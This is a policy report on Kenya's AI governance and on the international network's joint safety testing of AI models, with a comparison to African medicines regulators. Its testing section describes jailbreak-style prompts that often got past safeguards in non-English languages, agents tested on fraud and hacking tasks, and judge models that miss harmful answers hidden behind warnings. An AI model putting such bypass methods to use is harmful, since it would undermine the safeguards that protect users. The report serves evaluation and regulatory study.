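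On 7 October the Senate's technology committee recommended dropping the bill. iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* reports that the committee wanted the law to wait for the government's policy. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee also thought the rules and penalties were too heavy for a young industry. Fines could reach KSh5 million (about $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences carried up to two years in prison. The bill was listed for a second reading in the Senate on 26 November, but no outcome had been published by 1 December.

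Orembo (2026), in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*, had already warned in May that the bill risked getting ahead of the policy. Orembo sits on the committee drafting that policy, so she is not a neutral judge of which should come first. But the order matters, because a commissioner might have taken office under the bill only for the policy to assign the same work to someone else soon after.

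The ministry plans to send its policy to Cabinet by December 2026 and start work on its own AI bill in January. It may have to hurry, because the High Court has ordered ministers and Parliament to settle Kenya's policy and laws on AI by 13 May 2027. The deadline may come from a case that activists brought early in 2026. Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* reports that a judge refused to halt the state's use of AI immediately but agreed that the matter was urgent. From 1 January the government would have about 19 weeks, while Nyamu's bill took almost 33 weeks to get from publication to a committee report. A law written in 19 weeks, just before a general election, could easily create an institute and leave its funding for later.

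### The strategy's promises

Kenya's government launched its AI strategy for 2025–2030 in March 2025. The strategy requires KSh152 billion (roughly $1.2 billion), according to *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* (Njaaga, 2026). Its governance promises are more modest. *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, sets out four of them.

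| Promise | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A policy on AI and emerging technologies | Draft published in July, due at Cabinet by December |
| A "soft" regulatory framework | Several regulators have issued drafts |
| An AI Act, as AI matures in Kenya | Senate committee opposes the existing bill; work on a government bill due to start in January 2027 |
| Sandboxes to inform the rules | None named in CIPIT's account of progress |

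This is a respectable record for a strategy with four years left to run. The policy went from a first workshop in November 2025 (TechAfrica News, 2025) to a published draft in only eight months. The public then had two weeks to comment, from 21 July to 4 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*). Funding is the weak point. The strategy would cost about KSh30 billion a year if spread evenly, some of it from private investors, and the ministry has no AI budget line for the second year.

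The strategy also named fragmentation as one of Kenya's problems. The government has responded mainly by creating or proposing bodies to coordinate the others. The Cabinet set up an AI committee in June 2026. The draft policy would add a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat and working groups, and a separate draft policy on data proposes another council. By December, a committee on cyber threats had proposed another inter-agency mechanism, according to iAfrica's *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*.

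CIPIT welcomes the Cabinet committee because it could settle disputes over mandates and resources, and the committee may be best placed to get money from the Treasury. But coordination takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject. If one of them sat on four committees that each took two days a month, meetings and preparation would fill eight of about 21 working days.

### Regulators with drafts

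Kenya has a little regulatory oversight of AI, although *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, states that there is currently none. The Data Protection Act of 2019 offers some protection against automated decisions, and it applies to foreign companies that process Kenyans' personal data. The data protection office has also drafted guidance on AI. CIPESA, an organisation that works on digital policy in eastern and southern Africa, called the guidance a positive step but criticised it for citing only Kenyan laws.

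Other regulators are writing rules too. The central bank's draft guidelines ask banks that use advanced AI to consider bias and whether they can explain the AI's decisions. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft of *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Code of Practice for AI Applications* in 2024 but had not finalised it when CMS wrote its guide. The technical committee behind the draft included universities, software firms, the airports authority and a sugar company. These members can tell the bureau how organisations use AI, but some, such as the sugar company, are unlikely to have staff who can test it.

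Drafting a guideline costs much less than employing an inspector who can tell whether a bank has followed it. Counting the technical staff at the data protection office, the Communications Authority and the standards bureau, and the AI complaints they have resolved, would therefore measure capacity better than counting drafts. Kenya's central bank could also copy the Indian central bank's survey, which asked lenders what AI they used and how they checked it. This would take a questionnaire and a few analysts, and inspectors could use the results to decide where to look first.

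### What a small institute could do

A second article by Orembo, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), distinguishes the risks of a model's capabilities from the risks of its deployment. She accepts that capability risks, such as help with biological weapons, deserve serious attention. But a model can pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and medical translation that fails in an untested language. A Kenyan institute could look for these harms without access to unreleased models.

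The health ministry's tuberculosis software would be a good first case. Suppose the institute tries it on 1,000 old scans from Kenyan clinics, 100 of them from patients who had the disease. The software flags 90 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 patients without it. Half of the people flagged in this trial are ill. But if only one in 100 people who come for screening has tuberculosis, 10,000 scans would produce 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only one flagged patient in 12 would be ill. Clinics would need 1,080 laboratory tests to find out which ones. The ministry would want to know this before signing a contract, and could make the contract conditional on the result. The institute would need the scans, a radiologist and somebody who knows statistics.

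Testing AI models in local languages is another obvious job. A 2025 study found that AI models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and just four of them consistently, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. Swahili is one of the four. A Kenyan tester would therefore probably find more problems in Dholuo or Kikuyu than in Swahili, because a developer in California is less likely to have checked them. She could ask a chatbot the same tax question in Dholuo and in English and compare the answers.

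A small team could also start the public register of government AI systems proposed in the draft policy, at first as a spreadsheet listing what each system does, who supplied it and whether anyone has tested it. Handling complaints also takes little computing power. If 50 traders report that the same lending app refused them, an official with the legal power to demand records can ask the lender what data it used. Under the draft policy, people should get an explanation, human review and a way to correct unfair results, which would give the official standards to enforce.

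Kenya cannot yet test frontier models before release. Such testing requires specialists, secure computers and the developer's consent, and even Britain lost its access to new American models for 17 days in 2026. The draft policy would cover foreign companies whose systems are used in Kenya, but a developer would lose much less by leaving the Kenyan market than by leaving the European one. The chairman of the parliamentary committee, John Kiarie, asked the ministry how it would handle lawsuits against foreign technology companies.

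Kenya still can't ignore these models. Anthropic has reported removing an account that a single actor used to produce large amounts of Kenyan political content, and the country votes in 2027. A small security team could read the British institute's findings on a new model's hacking ability and decide which government systems to repair first. The team would be relying on someone else's test, and would still need to know enough to judge whether the findings applied to Kenya's systems.

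### Who pays and who trains

Foreign governments have supported much of the work so far. Germany, the EU, Canada's development research centre and the British foreign office were partners in developing the strategy, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The British High Commission is supporting the policy, and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, is the ministry's main partner in producing it, iAfrica reports. The International Science Council (2026) found that foreign grants and multinational companies also provide most of Kenya's funding for AI research.

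Kenya has clearly gained from donor support, since it has a strategy and a draft policy despite having no AI budget. The donors don't seem to have dictated the contents. The draft repeatedly stresses sovereignty and warns against depending on foreign infrastructure, which a foreign government would be unlikely to insist on.

Unlike writing a policy, running an institute means paying salaries every year. If 12 engineers cost KSh6 million each per year, and computers, offices and support staff double the bill, the institute would need KSh144 million a year, or about $1.1 million. This is less than 0.5% of the strategy's average annual cost, so the government could afford it if it raised even a small part of the money the strategy calls for.

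If donors paid the whole sum for two years and then stopped, the engineers would take their new skills to banks, AI companies or perhaps the donors. A declining grant would be safer. Donors could pay everything in the first year, then 75, 50 and 25 per cent in the next three, with the Treasury committing in writing to pay the rest. Over the four years, donors would pay KSh360 million and the Treasury KSh216 million. If the Treasury refused to sign, that would be clear before the engineers had given up other jobs.

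Computing power may be easier to get than staff. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* reports that Italy's ambassador told the forum about 1.5 million hours of processor time distributed with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, along with credits from Amazon and Microsoft. Those hours would keep about 170 processors running for a year. A tenth of them would be enough for a lot of chatbot testing, if a regulator or institute had people to write the tests.

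Developers are also offering help. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic in September, days after a company report on misuse named the country. The agreement covers skills, research and AI evaluation, among other things. *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* (KBC, the state broadcaster) mentions no sum of money, dates or access to unreleased models.

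The engineers who build these models are among the people best able to teach Kenyan officials how they work, but the officials would be learning to assess AI from a company whose products they may have to assess. The misuse report shows how much Kenya already depends on Anthropic's candour, since a Kenyan regulator could not see the account activity that the company saw. Training from several developers, or from a university, would reduce this dependence while still giving officials technical help.

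Companies can also leave. Techweez, the site that published Ngugi's article, reported in October that Microsoft was closing its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi. The closure may leave experienced engineers looking for work, but a government with no AI budget would struggle to hire them.

Universities are likely to stay longer. In September, Laban Ayiro, the head of Daystar University, asked the government to include private universities in AI research, saying they had the expertise and infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. He was arguing for his own institution, but a university could host the institute, as one does in Singapore, and take donors' money before Parliament passes a law.

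### Eswatini's standards centre

Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of little more than a million people, has started with a new AI standards centre. The centre is meant to guide companies across Africa in using AI responsibly, protect consumers better and make the continent less reliant on outside assessors, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. A centre like this could earn income that doesn't depend on donors by charging companies to check their products. It would also have to persuade larger countries to accept its assessments, since few companies would pay for one that counts only in Eswatini.

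The centre's aim is narrower than that of Kenya's proposed institute and easier for a poor country to achieve, though the launch does not prove that the centre can do the work. Kenya could take the same approach by finishing the standards bureau's code and training a few people to check products against it.

### Is it mimicry?

Kenya is not yet a case of isomorphic mimicry, or form without function, because it has not created the institute. Its ministry told Parliament openly that there was no money. The Senate committee also declined to set up a commissioner's office that would have looked good abroad. Parts of the draft policy address Kenyan problems that no foreign institute works on, such as pay transparency and mental health support for workers who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

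Kenya's diplomacy is harder to defend. The country has been a member of the network for two years but has no institute. In September its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, spoke of a planned declaration on AI safety with countries including Britain and Australia, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*. The same report presents Kenya as a leader in protecting African children from AI, though the country has no public team that could test whether a chatbot is safe for them. Outsiders may encourage this emphasis on formal commitments. *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (Kambua, 2026) describes a request for closer alignment with regional and international frameworks, which is much easier to achieve on paper than the stronger protection of human rights that the request also covers.

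The greater danger is that the institute opens with the duties in the draft and very few staff. If 200 high-risk systems a year each took two people six weeks to assess, the institute would need 52 assessors working 46 weeks a year. With six, it could assess 23 systems a year and would have to delay the other 177 or approve them without assessing them. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews warned that new organisations fail when they take on such loads too early.

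Kenya's institute would have a better chance of succeeding if it opened inside a university or an existing agency and began with two or three systems that the state already uses, such as the X-ray software and the tax chatbot. Supporters of an early launch can reply that even an empty institute gives the Treasury something to fund, donors someone to deal with and engineers somewhere to apply. Japan's government did sharply increase the budget of an institute that had done little testing, but that institute already had offices, money and staff. An announcement alone seems to attract little support, since India has announced an institute but does not yet have a working hub.

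By the end of 2028, the Treasury will have had two more budgets in which to fund permanent posts. If it has funded none, and no public body has changed a contract or a decision because of a Kenyan test, it will be fair to call Kenya's attempt mimicry, as critics have charged.

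## Joint testing between national institutes

Kenya has no AI safety institute, but two international reports on testing AI models list a "Kenya AISI" among the participants. A network of institutes ran both tests. Joint testing could let a small country learn cheaply from a larger one, because someone else supplies the software and computing power. So far it has given participants test questions and practice in grading answers. Fewer have practised running the tests, and nothing suggests that any gained access to unreleased models.

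### The network

Governments agreed to form the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India is not a member, and neither are Germany and Italy, although the Centre for Future Generations says both joined the Seoul agreement.

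At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also changed its mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain took over as coordinator. DSIT, the British science department, said the work would focus on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests.

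The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, and it builds on an earlier document from America's NIST. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to keep settings and scoring consistent so that results are comparable, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what to log.

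The network mentions no budget or staff of its own in its reports on its meetings and tests. The members' employees do the work, so the institutes with the most staff probably have the most say over what the network tests.

### Ten languages

The network's first exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot on one of Meta's Llama models. The second, which ran until February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, without the US. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* counts ten countries, perhaps because the network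 has ten members.

The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone could download. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are outdated, but the problems with the method still matter.

The test had 699 prompts in English. Of these, 400 dealt with privacy, crime and copyright, and 251 were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions. The other 48, about private and sensitive information, came from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. They probably belong to the dataset that Japan's AI institute had shared abroad under its own name.

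The participants translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, usually by correcting a machine translation. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

To make the results comparable, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages itself, using its open-source toolkit, Moonshot. A third AI model then graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether the tested model had refused the request. Singapore sent the answers to the other participants with a common grading guide, and people who spoke each language graded them again. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems. The published scores come from a single run in each language.

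The human graders accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually slightly safer in English. The largest weakness was in resisting tricks, which in Japan's own run worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

Some differences came from the translations. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's institute translated the prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

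A model could also pass because it didn't understand the question. The Telugu grader marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One model changed the name of a pupil's school from "Bunkyo High School" to "Bank High School", then declined to discuss him for privacy reasons. A regulator who saw only the safety score could not tell whether the model had good safeguards or simply understood Telugu poorly.

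### How the grader changes the score

Japan's institute published enough detail to show how much a score depends on the grader. The judge model and the human graders assessed the same 400 Japanese answers from each tested model.

| | Acceptable, according to the judge model | Acceptable, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 (89.8%) | 319 (79.8%) |
| Model 2 | 389 (97.3%) | 370 (92.5%) |

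If a regulator allowed a chatbot on the market only when at least 85 per cent of its answers were acceptable, the same answers from Model 1 would pass with the judge model and fail with the human graders. Model 2 scores higher with both, so a judge model might be good enough for choosing between two products. But the gap between the models is only 7.5 percentage points with the judge model, compared with almost 13 with the human graders.

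The judge model never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted, and the Japanese team thought it showed promise for screening. But it would save little work. The graders found 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1, and the judge model flagged 41 of them. Finding the other 40 would mean reading all 359 answers that it passed, instead of the full 400. The graders could also see the judge model's verdicts while they worked, which weakens the evidence that it raises no false alarms.

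Judge models often missed harmful advice when it followed a warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model mentioned "legal and ethical considerations" but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, includes a comparison of judge models with people that found similar problems in Indian languages. When they graded answers one at a time, their agreement averaged 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. If India's central bank wanted to test lenders' chatbots in 11 languages, it would therefore need human graders, at least until someone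 had checked the judge model in each language.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network published its next exercise in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The same nine participants tested agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

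Singapore's institute ran the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that mistakes could do no real harm. In one task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, but one tweet contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving out the password or asking the user what to do.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one agent and 23 per cent for the other. Drawing on lessons from the language tests, the organisers used two judge models instead of one and kept the models' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet. Depending on the language, one judge model's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. These disagreement rates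 are higher than in the language tests, but the models and tasks were also different.

Translation was harder because the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the agent might look safe because it never finished the harmful task. In Farsi, agents often began harmful tasks but could not complete them. Canada's team attributed this to a lack of skill and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

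Britain's institute led the part on hacking, with the EU AI Office and Australia. They gave two other agents 119 security puzzles and up to ten attempts at each, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set made the most difference. Rewording the agents' instructions had no significant effect overall, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of text), barely increased the number of puzzles solved. That last result may not hold for today's agents, which can work productively for much longer.

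The testers also found mistakes in the test itself. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was really named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report's summary also wrongly names Model F as the model that did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. The detailed results show that it was Model E, so they are the better guide for choosing settings for a new test.

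### What the participants gained

Only Singapore, Japan and Australia ran the models in the language tests. Six of the nine participants did so in the agent tests, including France and South Korea, which ran their own variations on the fraud and leak tasks, and Britain, the EU and Australia, which ran the hacking tests. More institutes were doing the technical work within a few months, though some of them already had the staff for it.

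Kenya's role grew too. Its team graded the Kiswahili answers in both exercises, and in the second it also wrote ten fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking results. Both reports list the same four people, who appear to be Kenya's contributors. In the agent tests, they or their colleagues had to grade 312 records, one for each of the two agents on each of the 156 tasks. Such grading is useful practice for anyone who may later have to judge a company's test results.

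Knowledge also moved in the other direction. Kenya's phishing tasks, written in Nairobi, mentioned the phone company Safaricom and its mobile payment service, M-Pesa. Singapore's team replaced these with Airtel and Airtel Money in the Hindi version, adapting the test for Indian users even though India isn't in the network.

The prompts from the language tests are public, so Kenya's data protection office could download the Kiswahili ones and try them on a bank's chatbot. Regulators in Tanzania and Uganda, which also use the language, could do the same even though their countries took no part. Since a country can get the test sets without joining the network, the main reason to join is the practice its staff gain in testing. That practice is of little use to a government that has no job for them.

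Neither exercise gave participants much practice in negotiating access to models. The models in the language tests were free to download. One agent in the later tests was a closed model, but there is no sign that participants had access to it before its release. An institute that wants to test a future model like Mythos would still have to persuade the developer to grant access.

Japan's experience suggests that joint testing may not make up for an institute's small staff. Its institute helped to lead both exercises, translated prompts and ran tests in Japanese, but the Cabinet Office's critical verdict came in April 2026, after both exercises.

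The EU AI Office was in a better position to use what it learned. It ran hacking tests about a year before it could enforce the law on developers of general-purpose models, so its engineers could practise with British and Australian colleagues first. This is the most direct route from the joint tests to a regulator, because the AI Office is itself a regulator. But it also had far more staff than Japan's institute. The two cases fit the idea of absorptive capacity, though they can't prove it.

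### Declarations and paid work

In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, backed creating an ASEAN AI Safety Network. A regional network has a practical advantage because neighbours often share languages. Malay is an official language in Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore, and is closely related to Indonesian. In the joint tests, models that received Malay prompts sometimes drifted into Indonesian. People from the region could notice this quickly and judge whether it mattered to users.

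In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, United Nations members asked the secretary-general to propose ways of paying for AI capacity building through voluntary contributions. They asked him to consider a global fund, which a UN advisory body had recommended. Such a fund could pay for computing power and training in countries that no testing network has invited to join.

Both began as political declarations. These can be valuable because they give officials permission to spend time on a subject, but a funded programme also needs a named payer, a sum, a period and somebody to do the work. The joint tests, by contrast, had people to do the work but no published common fund. Singapore's institute did most of the work of running and analysing the language tests, so the other participants could contribute just a few people's time.

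That arrangement depends on the lead institute's goodwill. If Singapore decided to spend the money at home, Kenya would lose both the computing power and the technical support. A UN fund would take longer to start, but with several donors it could survive losing one. A regional network could combine the two approaches by asking its richest members to run the tests and an outside fund to pay graders in the poorest.

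### When pooling helps

Countries that need the same test can save a lot of work by developing it together. Suppose that designing the tasks and software takes one person 12 months, and that translating and grading in each language takes two more. Nine countries would need 126 person-months working separately but only 30 working together. If the lead institute did the design, each of the others would contribute two.

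The main objection to pooling is that it produces a real saving only if the joint test covers something each country would have tested anyway. The institutes that supply the staff and money are likely to choose the subjects, and the Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that unequal funding could affect members' influence. In the language tests, Telugu speakers graded questions about pupils at Japanese schools. In the agent tests, Kenya wrote ten of the 156 tasks on fraud and leaks. Neither exercise covered the harms from credit scoring and medical translation that Orembo raised in Kenya.

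Kenya remains free to run its own tests, but it has few specialists. If they spend a month reading an agent's attempts at a security puzzle, they can't spend that month on the health ministry's tuberculosis software. Supporters of joint testing can reply that the work is still useful to Kenya, because fraud and leaked passwords are problems everywhere and learning to write a grading guide helps whatever the subject.

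The objection therefore seems to apply more to the subjects of the tests than to the methods. A small country gains from using the same software, settings and grading rules as everyone else, because it can then compare its results and borrow from others, but it gains much less from using the same questions. The network could let each participant fill a fixed share of the tasks, perhaps a fifth, with problems from its own regulators, while the lead institute continued to pay for the computing.

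France's evaluation institute has published advice that would help members choose those tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, testers should first identify the decision a test will inform, who will make that decision and which results would change it. They should then try a light test before paying for a deeper one. Kenya's central bank could follow this advice by checking whether a lender's chatbot states repayment terms correctly in Kiswahili. A test with fifty questions and two graders would show whether a larger one was worth the money.

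## How African medicines regulators gained technical capacity

The oldest AI safety institutes are only three years old, too new to show whether technical skill lasts in countries with small budgets. Medicines regulation has a longer record. African governments have spent more than a decade building agencies that can judge evidence from much richer companies, and the World Health Organization (WHO) rates these agencies publicly. By August 2026, ten African countries had a regulator that WHO considered stable and well functioning, up from none before 2018.

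These regulators are in a similar position to a country that uses AI models built abroad, because Africa imports more than 70 per cent of its medicines and almost all its vaccines (KT Press, *From Kigali, Africa Moves to Break Down Barriers to Medicines Regulation*, 2026). In WHO surveys from 2019 and 2020, laboratories found quality problems in 190 of the 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs they fully tested (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2025).

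### What level 3 requires

WHO rates regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, a checklist of more than 250 indicators that it developed with support from the Gates Foundation. Level 1 means that the basic elements of regulation are in place, level 2 that the system is still developing, level 3 that the regulator performs the essential functions reliably, and level 4 that it is advanced and keeps improving. No African country has reached level 4, according to The Standard's *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level*.

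WHO (2023) explains the scoring in a manual for assessors. The checklist covers functions such as registering medicines, inspecting factories, testing samples and watching for side effects. To reach level 3 in one function, a regulator must fully meet every requirement for levels 1 and 2 and at least 90 per cent of those for level 3. It must also have started on the rest and have a plan to finish them within a year. Its lowest-scoring function determines its overall level.

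A regulator gets three-quarters of a point for a requirement it has met only recently, and a full point once it has shown that it meets the requirement consistently. This makes isomorphic mimicry harder, because a new law or organisation chart won't earn full marks if the work isn't getting done. But the tool generally doesn't measure staff competence directly, so assessors judge it from the regulator's output, or sometimes by watching an inspection.

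The regulator scores itself first, and WHO checks the evidence. A team of WHO staff and outside experts, including people from other countries' regulators, then formally assesses the regulator. Gaps go into a development plan, which lists what the government and donors should fund next.

| Country | When it reached level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 2018 | 1 |
| Ghana | 2020 | 2 |
| Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 2022 | 5 |
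| Zimbabwe | By June 2024 | 6 |
| Rwanda, Senegal | December 2024 | 8 |
| Ethiopia | By May 2026 | 9 |
| Mozambique | August 2026 | 10 |

The dates up to 2022 come from The Herald's *Zimbabwe makes strides in medicine regulation*, and WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026) lists all ten countries. The ratings don't all cover the same products. South Africa's is for vaccines, and SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) reports that the country kept it after WHO reassessed its regulator in 2026.

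A good rating also doesn't guarantee that patients can get approved medicines. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, a review of earlier studies, found that half the essential medicines in Tanzania were unregistered, compared with 28 per cent in Kenya. Tanzania was the first African country to reach level 3, and Kenya's regulator was still at level 2 when The Standard reported on it. Regulators can only register medicines that companies choose to submit.

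### How ZaZiBoNa assesses a medicine

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZaZiBoNa in 2013 to share the work of assessing medicines. The name combines the first two letters of each country's name and means "look to the future" in Nyanja, a Zambian language. All four regulators had long queues of applications, high staff turnover and little money. By 2021 all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, were taking part. The process has five steps, according to Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*:

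1. A company sends the same dossier, its file of evidence on the medicine, to at least two active member countries. It pays each country's fee and asks for a joint assessment.
2. The scheme's coordinator chooses one country to write the first assessment and another to review it. The company learns which countries are taking part and signs a letter of consent.
3. Assessors in those two countries do the work at home, and WHO checks the quality of their reports.
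4. Assessors from all the active members discuss the reports at a quarterly meeting. They agree on one list of questions for the company and usually make a recommendation after two rounds.
5. Each country decides for itself whether to register the medicine.

Suppose a company wants to sell a generic epilepsy drug in Zambia, Namibia and Malawi. Zambia's regulator writes the first assessment and Namibia's reviews it. Malawi's assessors join the discussion, and their agency can then register the drug without assessing the whole dossier itself.

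The scheme was easy to join because it has no legal power over its members, and each country kept its fees and its final decision. Countries take turns hosting and paying for the meetings. WHO, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and a British-funded programme have also contributed. Manufacturers pay for joint factory inspections, which normally involve a lead inspector, a second inspector and an observer, each from a different country.

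Only active members write assessments, while other members observe. To be an active member, a country needs a law on registering medicines and staff who can already assess a dossier or inspect a factory. The rules therefore require absorptive capacity, the skill a country must have before it can learn by doing the work. WHO's checks and the 16 training sessions held in the first six years then help improve that skill.

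### What the evaluations found

Sithole and colleagues based their 2020 evaluation on the scheme's records and published statistics. At least one of them worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates the scheme, so the evaluation was not fully independent. By October 2019 the scheme had considered 289 products and finished with 203. It had recommended 56 per cent of these and advised against 20 per cent, and companies had withdrawn the rest.

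The scheme's median time to a recommendation was five months in 2014 and nine months, its target, from 2015 to 2017. It rose to 18 months in 2018 and returned to nine in 2019. Some countries had sent the agreed questions to companies late or not at all, and most still tracked applications by hand.

*Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed all nine active members of the scheme in 2021. By then the scheme had assessed 333 applications, taking a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation. All nine regulators said it had built their capacity to assess medicines, but only two said it led to faster approval. These are the regulators' own opinions, and nobody tested their assessors before and after the regulators joined.

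Some of the countries took more than 650 days to approve medicines through their national procedures in 2020. The scheme's 12 months can't be compared directly with that figure, because they end when the scheme makes its recommendation, before any country has registered the medicine. In a similar East African scheme, national registration took a median of seven months after the joint recommendation, against a target of three, according to *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*. If southern African countries took as long, the total would be 19 months, only about two months less than 650 days. This probably explains why so few regulators thought approvals had become faster.

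Companies that develop new medicines also reported delays. None of those surveyed for *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* had received a ZaZiBoNa report within the time the scheme allows. Their experience may not be typical, because 95 per cent of the products in the 2020 evaluation were generics.

The delays after joint assessment matter because the scheme was supposed to give companies access to several markets at once. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* cites a count of 235 jointly assessed products, of which countries had registered 152. The other 83 may include medicines that the assessors had advised against, so slow national agencies may not be to blame for all of them. The same review puts the cost of a joint recommendation at only $2,768, though this may leave out some of the assessors' salaries.

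The table combines the staff numbers from the 2021 survey with WHO's ratings in August 2026.

| Active member | Staff | Assessors | Assessors working on ZaZiBoNa | Level 3 by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 93 | 9 | 9 | No |
| DR Congo | 300 | 75 | 4 | No |
| Malawi | 53 | 8 | 4 | No |
| Mozambique | 87 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Namibia | 17 | 8 | 6 | No |
| South Africa | 237 | 33 | 12 | Yes (vaccines) |
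| Tanzania | 290 | 59 | 20 | Yes |
| Zambia | 120 | 18 | 14 | No |
| Zimbabwe | 135 | 20 | 20 | Yes |

Four of the nine active members have reached level 3, compared with six of the African Union's other 46 members. The scheme can't account for all of this difference, because it only accepts countries as active members if they already have some capacity. Three of its four founders have not reached level 3 after 13 years of working together. Staff numbers don't explain the ratings either. DR Congo had more than eight times as many assessors as Mozambique but a lower rating five years later.

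### Mozambique's route to level 3

Mozambique is the most encouraging of these cases for a small AI regulator. Its medicines agency, ANARME, had only nine assessors in 2021, five of whom worked on ZaZiBoNa, and it reached level 3 in 2026.

Outside help was important from the beginning. WHO said in a speech published by Club of Mozambique that it had supported the creation of ANARME and Mozambique's progress to level 2. It then worked with the agency on the gaps its assessments had found, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'*. The agency also had a continuing use for its new skills, because companies kept submitting medicines whether or not a donor was paying for a course.

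To reach level 3, a regulator must meet every level 2 requirement, including documented evidence that it makes its decisions independently of manufacturers, distributors and the bodies that buy medicines for the state. ANARME has therefore presumably shown this, but it could still depend on a minister for its budget or the appointment of its head.

Companies that use ZaZiBoNa pay a fee to each country, so ANARME presumably earns something from applications, but there appears to be no published figure for the share of its budget that comes from fees. Its current number of assessors is also unclear. Without these figures, one can't tell how much of its work the agency could continue if its foreign supporters left.

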